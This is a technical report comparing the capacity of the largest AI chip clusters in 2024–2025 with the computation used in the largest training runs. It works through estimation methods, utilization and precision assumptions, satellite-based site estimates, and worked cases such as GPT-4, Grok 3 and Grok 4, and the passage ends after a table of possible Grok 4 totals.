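# The gap between the largest AI clusters and the largest training runs, 2024–2025

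## What is compared: installed chips and the computation in one training run

Companies that develop large AI models train them on specialized chips, usually Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), which they install in data centers by the tens or hundreds of thousands. In 2024 and 2025, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft brought clusters of 100,000 or more chips into service. Most of the models they released in those years took less computation to train than a cluster of that size could deliver in a few months.

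Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI had the use of about 1.74 million "H100-equivalents" at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The largest training run known to Epoch AI by mid-2026, which produced xAI's Grok 4, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. At a third of their peak 16-bit speed, 1.74 million H100s would complete that many operations in about ten days. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual length of a leading training run at two to four months.

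The ten-day figure is crude. It compares OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 with xAI's training run for Grok 4, which took place months earlier. OpenAI's chips are also spread across many sites, and the company uses them much of the time to answer users. A fair comparison needs common units and some care about which chips and which computation to count.

### What a training run does

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it used. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or cluster. Many chips multiply and add in a single step, which Epoch AI counts as two FLOP, as manufacturers usually do when stating chip speeds.

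A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training the chips take in text that software has cut into short pieces called tokens, and for each token they calculate the model's prediction of the next one (the forward pass). They then work back through the model to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error (the backward pass), and adjust the parameters slightly. The cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. A forward pass costs roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token and a backward pass roughly four, which leads to a rule of thumb:

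run FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so only the parameters active for each token count. The rule is rough but usable. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues, which includes the extra computation for long texts, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

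The final training run is the one that produced a released model. It includes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of data, and post-training, the later stages (including reinforcement learning) that shape its skills and conduct. It excludes earlier experiments. The boundary is not sharp, and regulators have had to define it in some detail. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accompany the EU's AI Act, which attaches duties to models above certain sizes. The *Guidelines* count the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including data the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, all 100 count. The *Guidelines* exclude exploratory research, failed experiments, safety tests, and the training of a larger "parent" model from which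 a smaller one learns. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also excludes versions of a model that the developer abandoned.

These exclusions matter a good deal for the comparison with installed chips, because a company can keep a cluster busy for months on trial runs and abandoned versions, work that isn't reflected in the size of the model it finally releases.

### Clusters and fleets

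A cluster is a group of chips at one site or campus, on a network fast enough for them to train one model together. A fleet is all the chips a company owns or rents, at every site and for every purpose. OpenAI's fleet has 1.74 million H100-equivalents, nearly all rented from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. The largest site known to Epoch AI at the end of 2025 was an Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses. It had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of the number in OpenAI's fleet.

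Epoch AI warns that the operator of a large data center may not use it as one training cluster, even if a network connects all its servers. Engineers can also link several campuses for one run, though this was still uncommon in 2026 and the examples fell short of the largest scale. Even so, a site's capacity is a reasonable first guess at the size of the cluster it can hold, while a fleet's capacity is a poor one because it includes chips used for inference (running finished models for users) and research experiments.

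### H100-equivalents and numerical precision

Chips differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor way to compare clusters. A cluster's size in H100-equivalents is the combined peak speed of its chips divided by the peak speed of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts one chip in Nvidia's GB200 system, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, as about 2.5 H100s, and one Amazon Trainium2 chip as about two-thirds of an H100.

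Chip counts can mislead because a GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs. Nvidia sells the superchips in a rack called the GB200 NVL72, which holds 36 of them, or 72 GPUs. Epoch AI finds that industry sources who report "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs. A reader who took the phrase to mean superchips would estimate twice the site's actual capacity.

A second factor of two comes from precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. An H100 has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the 16-bit format BF16 and 1.979 × 10¹⁵ in the 8-bit format FP8, which is less exact and twice as fast. (Nvidia's data sheets normally print figures twice as high again. Those assume "sparsity", a method of skipping zeros that most training does not use, and Epoch AI halves them.)

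Epoch AI bases its figures for sites and fleets on 8-bit speed because, to its knowledge, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. In 2025, Erben and colleagues still called 16-bit the industry standard, at least among runs whose developers had published the format. Estimates of individual runs often still use 16-bit speed. When Epoch AI compared research spending with the cost of final runs, for example, it used the peak 16-bit speed for any model whose developer had not specifically reported 8-bit training.

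Multiplying a site's H100-equivalents by the 8-bit peak, then comparing the product with a run estimated at the 16-bit peak, makes the gap look twice as large as it is. The same error can occur when converting long-range forecasts into chip counts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will reach 2 × 10²² FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. That equals about 20 million H100s at their 16-bit peak, but dividing by the 8-bit peak would give only 10 million.

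The number of H100-equivalents is the same at 16-bit and 8-bit precision if a chip's 8-bit peak, like the H100's, is twice its 16-bit peak. But a developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can record up to twice as many FLOP from the same chips in the same number of days, because neither the Commission, the Frontier Model Forum nor Epoch AI's database of models gives an 8-bit operation less weight than a 16-bit one.

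### From installed chips to a run's FLOP

One identity connects the hardware to the run:

run FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × effective training time × seconds × share of the chips assigned to the run

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Chips | The number of chips installed in the cluster |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | The maximum speed of one chip at a stated precision |
| Utilization (MFU, for "model FLOP utilization") | The share of peak FLOP/s that goes into the model's own arithmetic while training is running |
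| Effective training time | The share of the run's calendar time in which training advances, as opposed to standing still or repeating lost work |
| Seconds | The calendar length of the run; 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds |
| Share of the chips | The part of the cluster that the company gives to this run and not to users, experiments or other models |

Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At their peak 16-bit speed, these chips would need 27 days to perform the run's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but no run comes near that speed. With 40% utilization and 95% effective training time, both round figures chosen for illustration, the same work takes 71 days.

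Utilization falls short of 100% mainly because chips wait for data to move through memory, for messages from other chips, and for earlier steps to finish. Some chips also repeat calculations to save memory, and this extra work does not count as the model's own arithmetic. Erben and colleagues give a utilization range of 20% to 60% for language models, while Epoch AI's guide to its database gives 30% to 50% for large runs. Epoch AI assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining in its comparison of research and training costs. Choosing a different value from these ranges can change an estimate of a run's computation as much as choosing a different precision.

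Some published utilization figures already include downtime. The Commission's formula, C = N · L · H · U, multiplies the number of chips, the duration, the peak speed and the average utilization over the whole duration, so idle time lowers U. Erben and colleagues likewise report the interruptions to Llama 3's training, about one every three hours, as a loss of roughly 1% in utilization. If a cluster achieves 40% while training is running and training advances 90% of the time, the average over the whole run is 36%. Multiplying that 36% by 90% again counts the downtime twice and understates the run's computation by a tenth. Similarly, the Commission's N is the number of chips the run used, so it already includes the last factor of the identity.

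Estimators can also use the identity in reverse, but this needs more caution. Most developers of leading models publish neither parameter counts nor token counts, so estimators can't use the 6 × parameters × tokens method. They may instead start from a cluster the company is known to have, assume a duration, a utilization and a share of the chips, and multiply. Where developers have disclosed enough for both methods, the two usually agree, and Erben and colleagues cite a maximum difference of a factor of two. Where they have not, the margins are much wider. Epoch AI grades its estimates from "confident" (within a factor of 3, at 90% confidence) through "likely" (a factor of 10) to "speculative" (a factor of about 31). An estimate based on a cluster's size is also weak evidence of how much of that cluster the company used, because the estimator had to assume that share.

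### Why the difference matters

Forecasters and regulators often infer the size of training runs from hardware. For example, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the largest run of each future year from the cost of the hardware cluster, its computing speed per dollar, and the length of the run. In its median scenario, the largest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030, and more than 200 notable models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. If companies build clusters that large but use only part of each to train any one model, the largest runs will be smaller than projected, and fewer models will probably exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

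The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and places extra obligations on its developer. The Commission lets developers estimate the total from their hardware, provided the result is accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators because it is simple to apply, works for any training technique and lets developers keep their training methods private. They add that outsiders could check coarse estimates using public information and the cooperation of the companies that supply the computing power. They also expected companies to use as much of their large clusters as they could for training, but a regulator who relied on that expectation in 2025 would have overestimated the computation in many runs.

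It is unclear from the growth rates of training runs and data centers whether the gap between them is closing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. The capacity of the largest data center has grown about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, since xAI launched Colossus 1 in Memphis in August 2024. That estimate uses only ten data points, several of them from the same site at successive stages of expansion. When Epoch AI randomly varied the dates and capacities in 1,000 simulations, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, which overlaps with the range for training runs.

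The two rates suggest that runs have been catching up with sites, but they cover different periods. Epoch AI also estimates that about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 came from training for longer rather than from using more hardware. The latest runs may also have fallen behind the trend, which was fitted from 2020 onward. At fivefold annual growth, the record would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Grok 4 was still the largest run that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026, although a company may have kept a larger one private.

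## What the largest clusters could have delivered

A cluster's ceiling is the most FLOP it could have put into one training run over a stated number of days, at a stated precision and utilization. To calculate it, an outsider needs the number of chips at the site and the date they started running. The date matters because some of these sites doubled or tripled in size within a year.

### Sites and dates

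Most of the sizes below come from Epoch AI's data set, which tracks each site building by building. The more exact figures for two Microsoft sites that OpenAI uses come from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear* and *Microsoft Project Osmium*.

The data set lacks the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 4. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), held on October 30, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the Llama 4 models were training on a cluster "bigger than 100k H100s". Meta (2025) later put the number at 129,000. To make room, the company emptied five production data centers and turned them into a single cluster within a few months. The figure of 129,000 is plausible because in late 2023 Meta had built two clusters of 24,000 H100s, each designed to use all the power in one data center building, and five such buildings would hold about 120,000.

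| Date | Site | Company using it at the time | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Tennessee | xAI | 100,000 |
| October 2024 | Llama 4 cluster | Meta | over 100,000 (later given as 129,000) |
| January 2025 | Goodyear, Arizona | OpenAI (likely), Microsoft | 58,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 200,000 |
| March 2025 | Project Osmium, Iowa | OpenAI | 156,000 |
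| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 300,000 |
| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 280,000 |
| September 2025 | Goodyear | OpenAI (likely), Microsoft | 205,000 |
| September 2025 | Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 130,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | OpenAI (likely), Microsoft (likely) | 370,000 |
| October 2025 | Colossus 2, Tennessee | xAI | 280,000 |
| October 2025 | Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 92,000 |
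| December 2025 | Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 250,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Anthropic | 470,000 |
| January 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 410,000 |

Much of this capacity arrived in the second half of 2025, when the clusters in the table, excluding Anthropic's site, grew from about 540,000 to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Until March 2025, only xAI and Meta had a cluster on this list with 100,000 or more H100-equivalents. Prometheus, which Meta describes as a one-gigawatt cluster spread over several data center buildings, weatherproof tents and rented space nearby, was still under construction in September 2025. It can't have contributed to any model that Meta released before then.

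Epoch AI lists Colossus 1, with 100,000 chips, as the record holder from September 2024 to February 2025. If all 129,000 of Meta's H100s were running by autumn 2024, Meta held the record for part of that period. Epoch AI acknowledges that its list is probably missing at least one site.

How far each site worked as one cluster is less certain than its size. In *100,000 H100 Clusters*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Nishball (2024) point out that a "100,000-chip cluster" generally means a campus, because no single building could then supply the 150 megawatts required. The evidence that a site worked as one cluster is best for Meta's, which the company describes as a single cluster, and for Colossus 1. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (September 2025) called Colossus 1 the largest fully operational "single-coherent cluster" outside Google, which trains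 across several data centers. The evidence is weaker for Project Osmium, which Epoch AI thinks holds three generations of Nvidia chips (A100, H100 and B200), and whose oldest building reportedly dates from the training of GPT-3.5. A developer would probably not spread one run over such a mixture, so the 156,000 figure may overstate the computing power the site could devote to one run.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now lists Anthropic as the site's user, following an agreement of May 2026. In 2024 and 2025, xAI used the cluster.

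### How outsiders estimate a site's size

Companies seldom publish how many chips a site has, and others may doubt the numbers they do publish. xAI disclosed the count for Colossus 1, but industry experts questioned whether the company had the electricity or the skill to run 100,000 H100s at once. Semafor, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported in *Elon Musk's new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone* that all 100,000 had come online together in late September 2024. Epoch AI dates this to September 2.

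For most other sites the estimate begins with electricity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the procedure. Analysts locate the buildings on satellite images, follow the stages of construction, and count the cooling units outside, since the site has to remove as heat almost all the power its chips draw. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, predicts the capacity of each unit from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. From this they calculate the power available to servers and network equipment, called IT power:

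IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Permits provide a check on cooling estimates. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one Google building in Omaha and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Permits for backup generators also give an indication of a site's power use, although some large sites now install backup capacity well below that level.

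The next step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × 1.14)

According to Meta, a rack system with 72 Blackwell GPUs draws about 140 kilowatts, or 1.94 kilowatts per GPU. Multiplying by 1.14 to cover equipment outside the AI servers gives 2.2 kilowatts per GPU. Fairwater Atlanta had 321 megawatts of IT power in October 2025, enough to run about 145,000 of these GPUs. At 2.5 H100s each, they equal about 360,000 H100s.

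Epoch AI's figures for these buildings vary slightly, from about 370,000 H100-equivalents in its data set to 374,000 in its satellite explorer and 388,000 in *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, updated in July 2026. In *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) estimate that each Fairwater building of this type has more than 150,000 GPUs, which comes to at least 375,000 H100-equivalents. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* confirms the opening date of October 2025.

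The type of chip can matter as much as the power. Where nobody has disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from the chips the owner had acquired about a quarter earlier. At Goodyear, the first two buildings have about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while the two that opened in September 2025, which Epoch AI believes contain B200s, have about 1,200. If the newer buildings held H100s, the whole site would have about 145,000 H100-equivalents instead of 205,000.

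In a SemiAnalysis article on Microsoft, Ontiveros and colleagues count about 130,000 GPUs in four buildings at Goodyear: one with H100s from 2023, one with H200s from 2024, and two with GB200s from 2025. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, and on that basis Epoch AI's numbers imply about 117,000 GPUs, some 10% fewer. The two sources differ a little more on timing. Epoch AI interpolated between satellite images and dated the second building to January 2025, while SemiAnalysis says it was finished in 2024.

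Agreement between Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis is weaker evidence than it appears, because Epoch AI lists SemiAnalysis articles among its sources for both Goodyear and Project Osmium. SemiAnalysis's figures are also hard for outsiders to check. The Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that SemiAnalysis sells its data center model to clients and does not publish it, whereas Epoch AI's method is public but lacks full instructions for reading the satellite images.

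The two sources give nearly the same eventual size for Colossus 1 but differ on when the site reached it. The SemiAnalysis article of September 2025 lists about 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200 GPUs, which comes to 275,000 H100-equivalents, almost the same as Epoch AI's current 276,000. However, Epoch AI's dated series reaches 280,000 in July 2025, drops to 210,000 in September and October, and returns to 280,000 in November.

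Epoch AI expects its capacity estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true figure, and its dates to be within three months, 80% of the time. For other sites, such as Goodyear, Osmium and Abilene, it allows a factor of 1.5 and six months. Goodyear's capacity, estimated at 205,000, could therefore be anywhere from about 137,000 to 308,000.

Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, so its model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Using several sources for one site reduces the risk of such errors. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six, including substations, gas turbines, cooling units and a company report. Estimates from these sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled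 on 147.

None of these methods shows who is using the chips or for what. A satellite image of a working data center looks much the same whether the chips inside are training one large model, running hundreds of experiments or answering users.

### The ceiling for 100,000 H100s

With 100,000 H100s training in 16-bit BF16 for 100 days, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The combined peak speed is 100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ = 9.89 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
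2. Utilization of 40% reduces this to 3.96 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
3. One hundred days contain 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds.
4. The ceiling is 3.96 × 10¹⁹ × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

In FP8, an 8-bit format, the peak doubles to 1.979 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Utilization tends to be lower, because the arithmetic speeds up but much of the waiting for data and other chips remains. At 35% utilization, the same cluster delivers 6.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. FP8 therefore increases the compute the cluster could deliver by a factor of 1.75.

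Both utilization figures come from Patel and Nishball, who reported in June 2024 that AI companies were reaching up to 40% in 16-bit and 35% in 8-bit arithmetic on models with a trillion parameters. They also calculated that a 100-day run in FP8 would deliver about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This matches the result here, but because the inputs are the same, the match confirms only the arithmetic. Their utilization figures predate the first clusters of this size, and they warned that unreliable hardware could reduce utilization significantly. The calculation here does not separately subtract time lost to stoppages, and it assumes that every chip is used for the one run.

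For larger clusters the ceiling rises in proportion:

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | BF16 at 40%, 100 days | FP8 at 35%, 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 6.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Meta's Llama 4 cluster | 129,000 | 4.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Project Osmium, March 2025 | 156,000 | 5.3 × 10²⁶ | 9.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Colossus 1, February 2025 | 200,000 | 6.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
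| Fairwater Atlanta, October 2025 | 370,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁷ |

The Atlanta row assumes that a Blackwell chip is equivalent to as many H100s in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit. Meta's description of its Blackwell racks supports this. It lists 360 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit for 72 GPUs, a data-sheet figure that assumes sparsity. Without sparsity, the figure is half that, or 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per GPU, which is about 2.5 times an H100's 16-bit peak. The row also assumes that Blackwell chips were as ready for a large training run as H100s, which was doubtful in October 2025.

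### How far the ceiling moves

A hundred days and 40% are round numbers within the ranges that researchers report. The next table shows the ceiling for 100,000 H100s with other values, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP. Its 60-day and 120-day values correspond to the two to four months that Erben and colleagues consider usual.

| Length of run | BF16 at 30% | BF16 at 40% | FP8 at 25% | FP8 at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
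| 60 days | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 100 days | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| 120 days | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 7.2 |

The highest value is almost five times the lowest, although the chips are the same. With BF16 at 40% utilization, FP8 utilization would have to fall to 20% to eliminate FP8's advantage.

Errors in the estimated size of the site also affect the ceiling. If a site is 1.3 times smaller than Epoch AI's estimate and its engineers reached 30% utilization instead of 40%, the true ceiling is lower by a factor of about 1.7. If the estimator also assumes FP8 for a run that used BF16, the ceiling is overstated by a factor of more than three. For a single model, a shortfall of less than about 1.7 is therefore weak evidence that the developer left chips unused, even when the precision is known. Shortfalls of five or ten are much harder to explain by bad estimates.

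### A check against GPT-4

Patel and Nishball estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on roughly 20,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips over 90 to 100 days. They calculate that 100,000 H100s could repeat it in four days using 8-bit arithmetic (FP8). They also say that such a cluster has 31.5 times the peak speed of the one used for GPT-4, but this compares the H100s' 8-bit speed with the A100s' 16-bit speed. With 16-bit arithmetic on both, the ratio is about 16.

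In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (December 2025) calculated for Epoch AI that Fairwater Atlanta could complete 23 training runs of GPT-4's size each month, or around 70 in the time GPT-4's training took. Lee used the data center's speed at 16-bit precision, to match GPT-4's training.

The method used here gives a somewhat lower answer than Lee's 23. In 30 days, 370,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization in BF16 deliver 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to train GPT-4 about 18 times. Reaching 23 would require about 52% utilization, which is high for a large run. With FP8 at 35% utilization, the site could train GPT-4 about 31 times. Lee's figure lies between these two estimates, and the disagreement is no larger than the uncertainty about the site itself. By any of these estimates, one site could have repeated GPT-4's training in under two days by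 late 2025.

Lee's forecasts have held up less well. In the December 2025 note, Lee predicted that Fairwater Wisconsin would be able to complete more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, almost ten times Atlanta's rate. In Epoch AI's data from mid-2026, the largest planned stage for Wisconsin is 890,000 H100-equivalents, about 2.4 times Atlanta's size in October 2025. Construction plans change too often for projected sizes to be used in place of installed ones.

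### Which date to use

A model should be compared with the chips its developer had installed while the model was training. Capacity at the release date overstates what was available, because developers keep expanding their sites while they finish and test the model after the main run.

Goodyear shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose a model trained there for 100 days from mid-January 2025, used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in BF16, and was released in September. During training, the site had 58,000 H100-equivalents and a ceiling of 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the run used about three-quarters of that ceiling. By September, the site had grown to 205,000 H100-equivalents, with a ceiling of 7.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A comparison at the release date would suggest that the developer had used only about a fifth of its cluster's capacity. A comparison with Fairwater Atlanta a month later would show a gap of more than eightfold.

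The same error affects the whole field, and its size depends on how fast the largest sites grow. At 3.3-fold growth a year, a comparison made six months late inflates the gap by a factor of 1.8, and one made a year late inflates it by a factor of 3.3. The delay starts at the middle of the run, so if a model trains for 100 days and comes out three months after training ends, a comparison at its release date is already almost five months late.

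Some runs span a cluster's expansion. A run at Colossus 1 from January 1 to April 10, 2025, would have had 100,000 chips for its first 47 days and 200,000 for the other 53, an average of about 153,000. In BF16 at 40% utilization, its ceiling is 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, provided xAI could add the new chips without interrupting the run. Using the old or new size for the whole period would put the ceiling off by about a third.

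Even a building's opening date may be too early to count its GPUs as available. Ontiveros and colleagues, writing about xAI, caution that GPUs start working some time after the data center does. At Colossus 2 they counted 119 cooling units on August 22, 2025, enough for about 110,000 GB200 GPUs. Epoch AI dates the corresponding 280,000 H100-equivalents to October 19, two months later. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, but according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* the first building was not fully operational until about September 26. Counting those chips from the first delivery would credit OpenAI with up to three months of training capacity that it did not yet have.

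## What the largest training runs used

Developers rarely publish the size of their largest training runs, so most figures come from outsiders. In a list compiled in mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and 22 more that might have. It gives figures for 25 of the 33, and only two exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. These are xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶, a figure Epoch AI labels speculative. A cluster of 100,000 H100s training in BF16 at 40% utilization performs 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days.

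### Four ways to estimate a run

The most reliable way to estimate training compute is to multiply 6 × parameters × tokens, but this requires the developer to publish both numbers. Among the largest developers, mostly Meta and some Chinese companies do. The estimate also covers only pretraining unless the developer describes the later stages. Omitting those stages made little difference for Llama 3.1, but it matters more for models trained with long reinforcement learning.

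A second method multiplies chip-hours (the number of chips times the hours they ran) by the speed the chips probably sustained. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4 this way, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The chip-hours are usually uncertain, and even when they are known exactly, the estimate depends on precision and utilization. One H100-hour yields about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in BF16 at 30% utilization and 2.5 × 10¹⁸ in FP8 at 35%, a factor of 2.3.

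Chip-hours can be estimated from a training run's reported cost. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If that means $30 million, it would cover 15 million H100-hours at a rental price of about $2 an hour. That is enough for 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in BF16 at 40% utilization, or 3.7 × 10²⁵ in FP8 at 35%. But the phrase could also mean $20 million or $80 million, which widens the range to between 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI gives nearly the same range for the model, 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶, with a central estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁵. Anthropic also said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model, in a statement reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), which is consistent with the upper end of the range but does not narrow it.

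Developers rarely explain what a cost figure covers. It might include only the final training run or also the experiments before it, and a company that owns its chips may value an hour of chip time at well below the rental price.

When there is no information about a model's parameters, chips or money, Epoch AI estimates its training computation from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating scores to training computation, using models whose computation is known. It then finds the computation that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks. To check the method, Epoch AI removed known models one at a time and predicted each from the others. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵, and the estimate for the Chinese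 model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times its true value.

Benchmark scores are least useful for estimating the training computation of recent models, which matter most here. Developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same computation, so a curve fitted to older models tends to overestimate how much computation was used to train newer ones. Epoch AI therefore declined to apply the curve to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also excluded "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Their scores depend partly on the computation used for each answer, and the curve cannot separate this from training computation.

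### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on xAI's hardware, the training time, and public statements by xAI and its owner, Elon Musk. Epoch AI labels the estimate "high-precision", but it is hard to reconcile with the dates. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100s running by September 2, 2024. Musk announced on January 3, 2025, that pretraining was complete. In those 123 days, the cluster could have delivered up to 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in BF16 at 40% utilization. If the full cluster only came online in late September, as Semafor reported, the maximum drops to about 3.4 × 10²⁶. Reaching 4.6 × 10²⁶ would therefore have required unusually high utilization, training in FP8, or substantial post-training after the announcement.

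Musk's announcement also supports a lower figure, since he put Grok 3's pretraining at ten times the computation of Grok 2. Epoch AI estimates Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10²⁵, which makes Grok 3 about 3 × 10²⁶. That total fits the cluster and the dates without special assumptions. But "ten times" is a round number, and the Grok 2 estimate rests on similar statements from the same company.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours. It based this on what was known about Grok 3's training and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled it up. Epoch AI separately puts the run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing the FLOP by the H100-hours tests whether both figures can be right.

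Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips from February 2025, and 246 million GPU-hours on that many chips take 51 days, which fits easily into the months before the release. Each H100 would have had to average 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is 57% of its BF16 peak or 29% of its FP8 peak. In BF16, 57% is above the 30% to 50% that Epoch AI considers normal for large runs, and well above what Patel and Nishball reported for models of this scale. In FP8, 29% is ordinary. The GPU-hour and FLOP figures are therefore compatible if xAI trained mostly in FP8. If it used BF16 at 40% of peak, the same hours would have produced only 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

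This is a fairly weak test. Both figures come largely from xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague, and Epoch AI warns of significant uncertainty in both. Its estimates of Grok 4's cost ($490 million) and electricity use (310 gigawatt-hours) don't provide independent support, because it calculated both from the same 246 million chip-hours. For electricity, it assumed 700 watts per chip and made allowances for other equipment, cooling and average load. It calculated the cost once from rental prices and once from depreciation and power. Both methods gave $490 million, but this agreement doesn't test the chip-hours, which both methods took as given.

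Estimates of Grok 4's training compute differ mainly because of reinforcement learning. At the launch, xAI showed a slide suggesting that Grok 4 had received as much reinforcement learning as pretraining, and that its pretraining matched Grok 3's. It was unclear whether "as much" meant chip time or FLOP, and the same chip time yields far fewer FLOP in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. In pretraining, chips process long stretches of existing text in parallel, but in reinforcement learning the model has to generate its own attempts, often tens of thousands of tokens each, one token at a time. The chips then spend much of their time moving parameters out of memory instead of calculating.

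Prices give a rough idea of the difference. xAI charged five times as much for each token Grok 4 wrote as for each token it read ($15 against $3 per million). If that ratio reflects how well the chips are used, an hour of reinforcement learning yields perhaps a fifth of the FLOP of an hour of pretraining. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so a fifth is only a guess. Combining the two readings of the slide with the two estimates for Grok 3 gives four possible totals:

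| Reading of the slide | If Grok 3 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | If Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chip time, with a fifth of the FLOP | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 5.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Equal FLOP | 6.0 × 10²⁶ | 9.2 × 10²⁶ |

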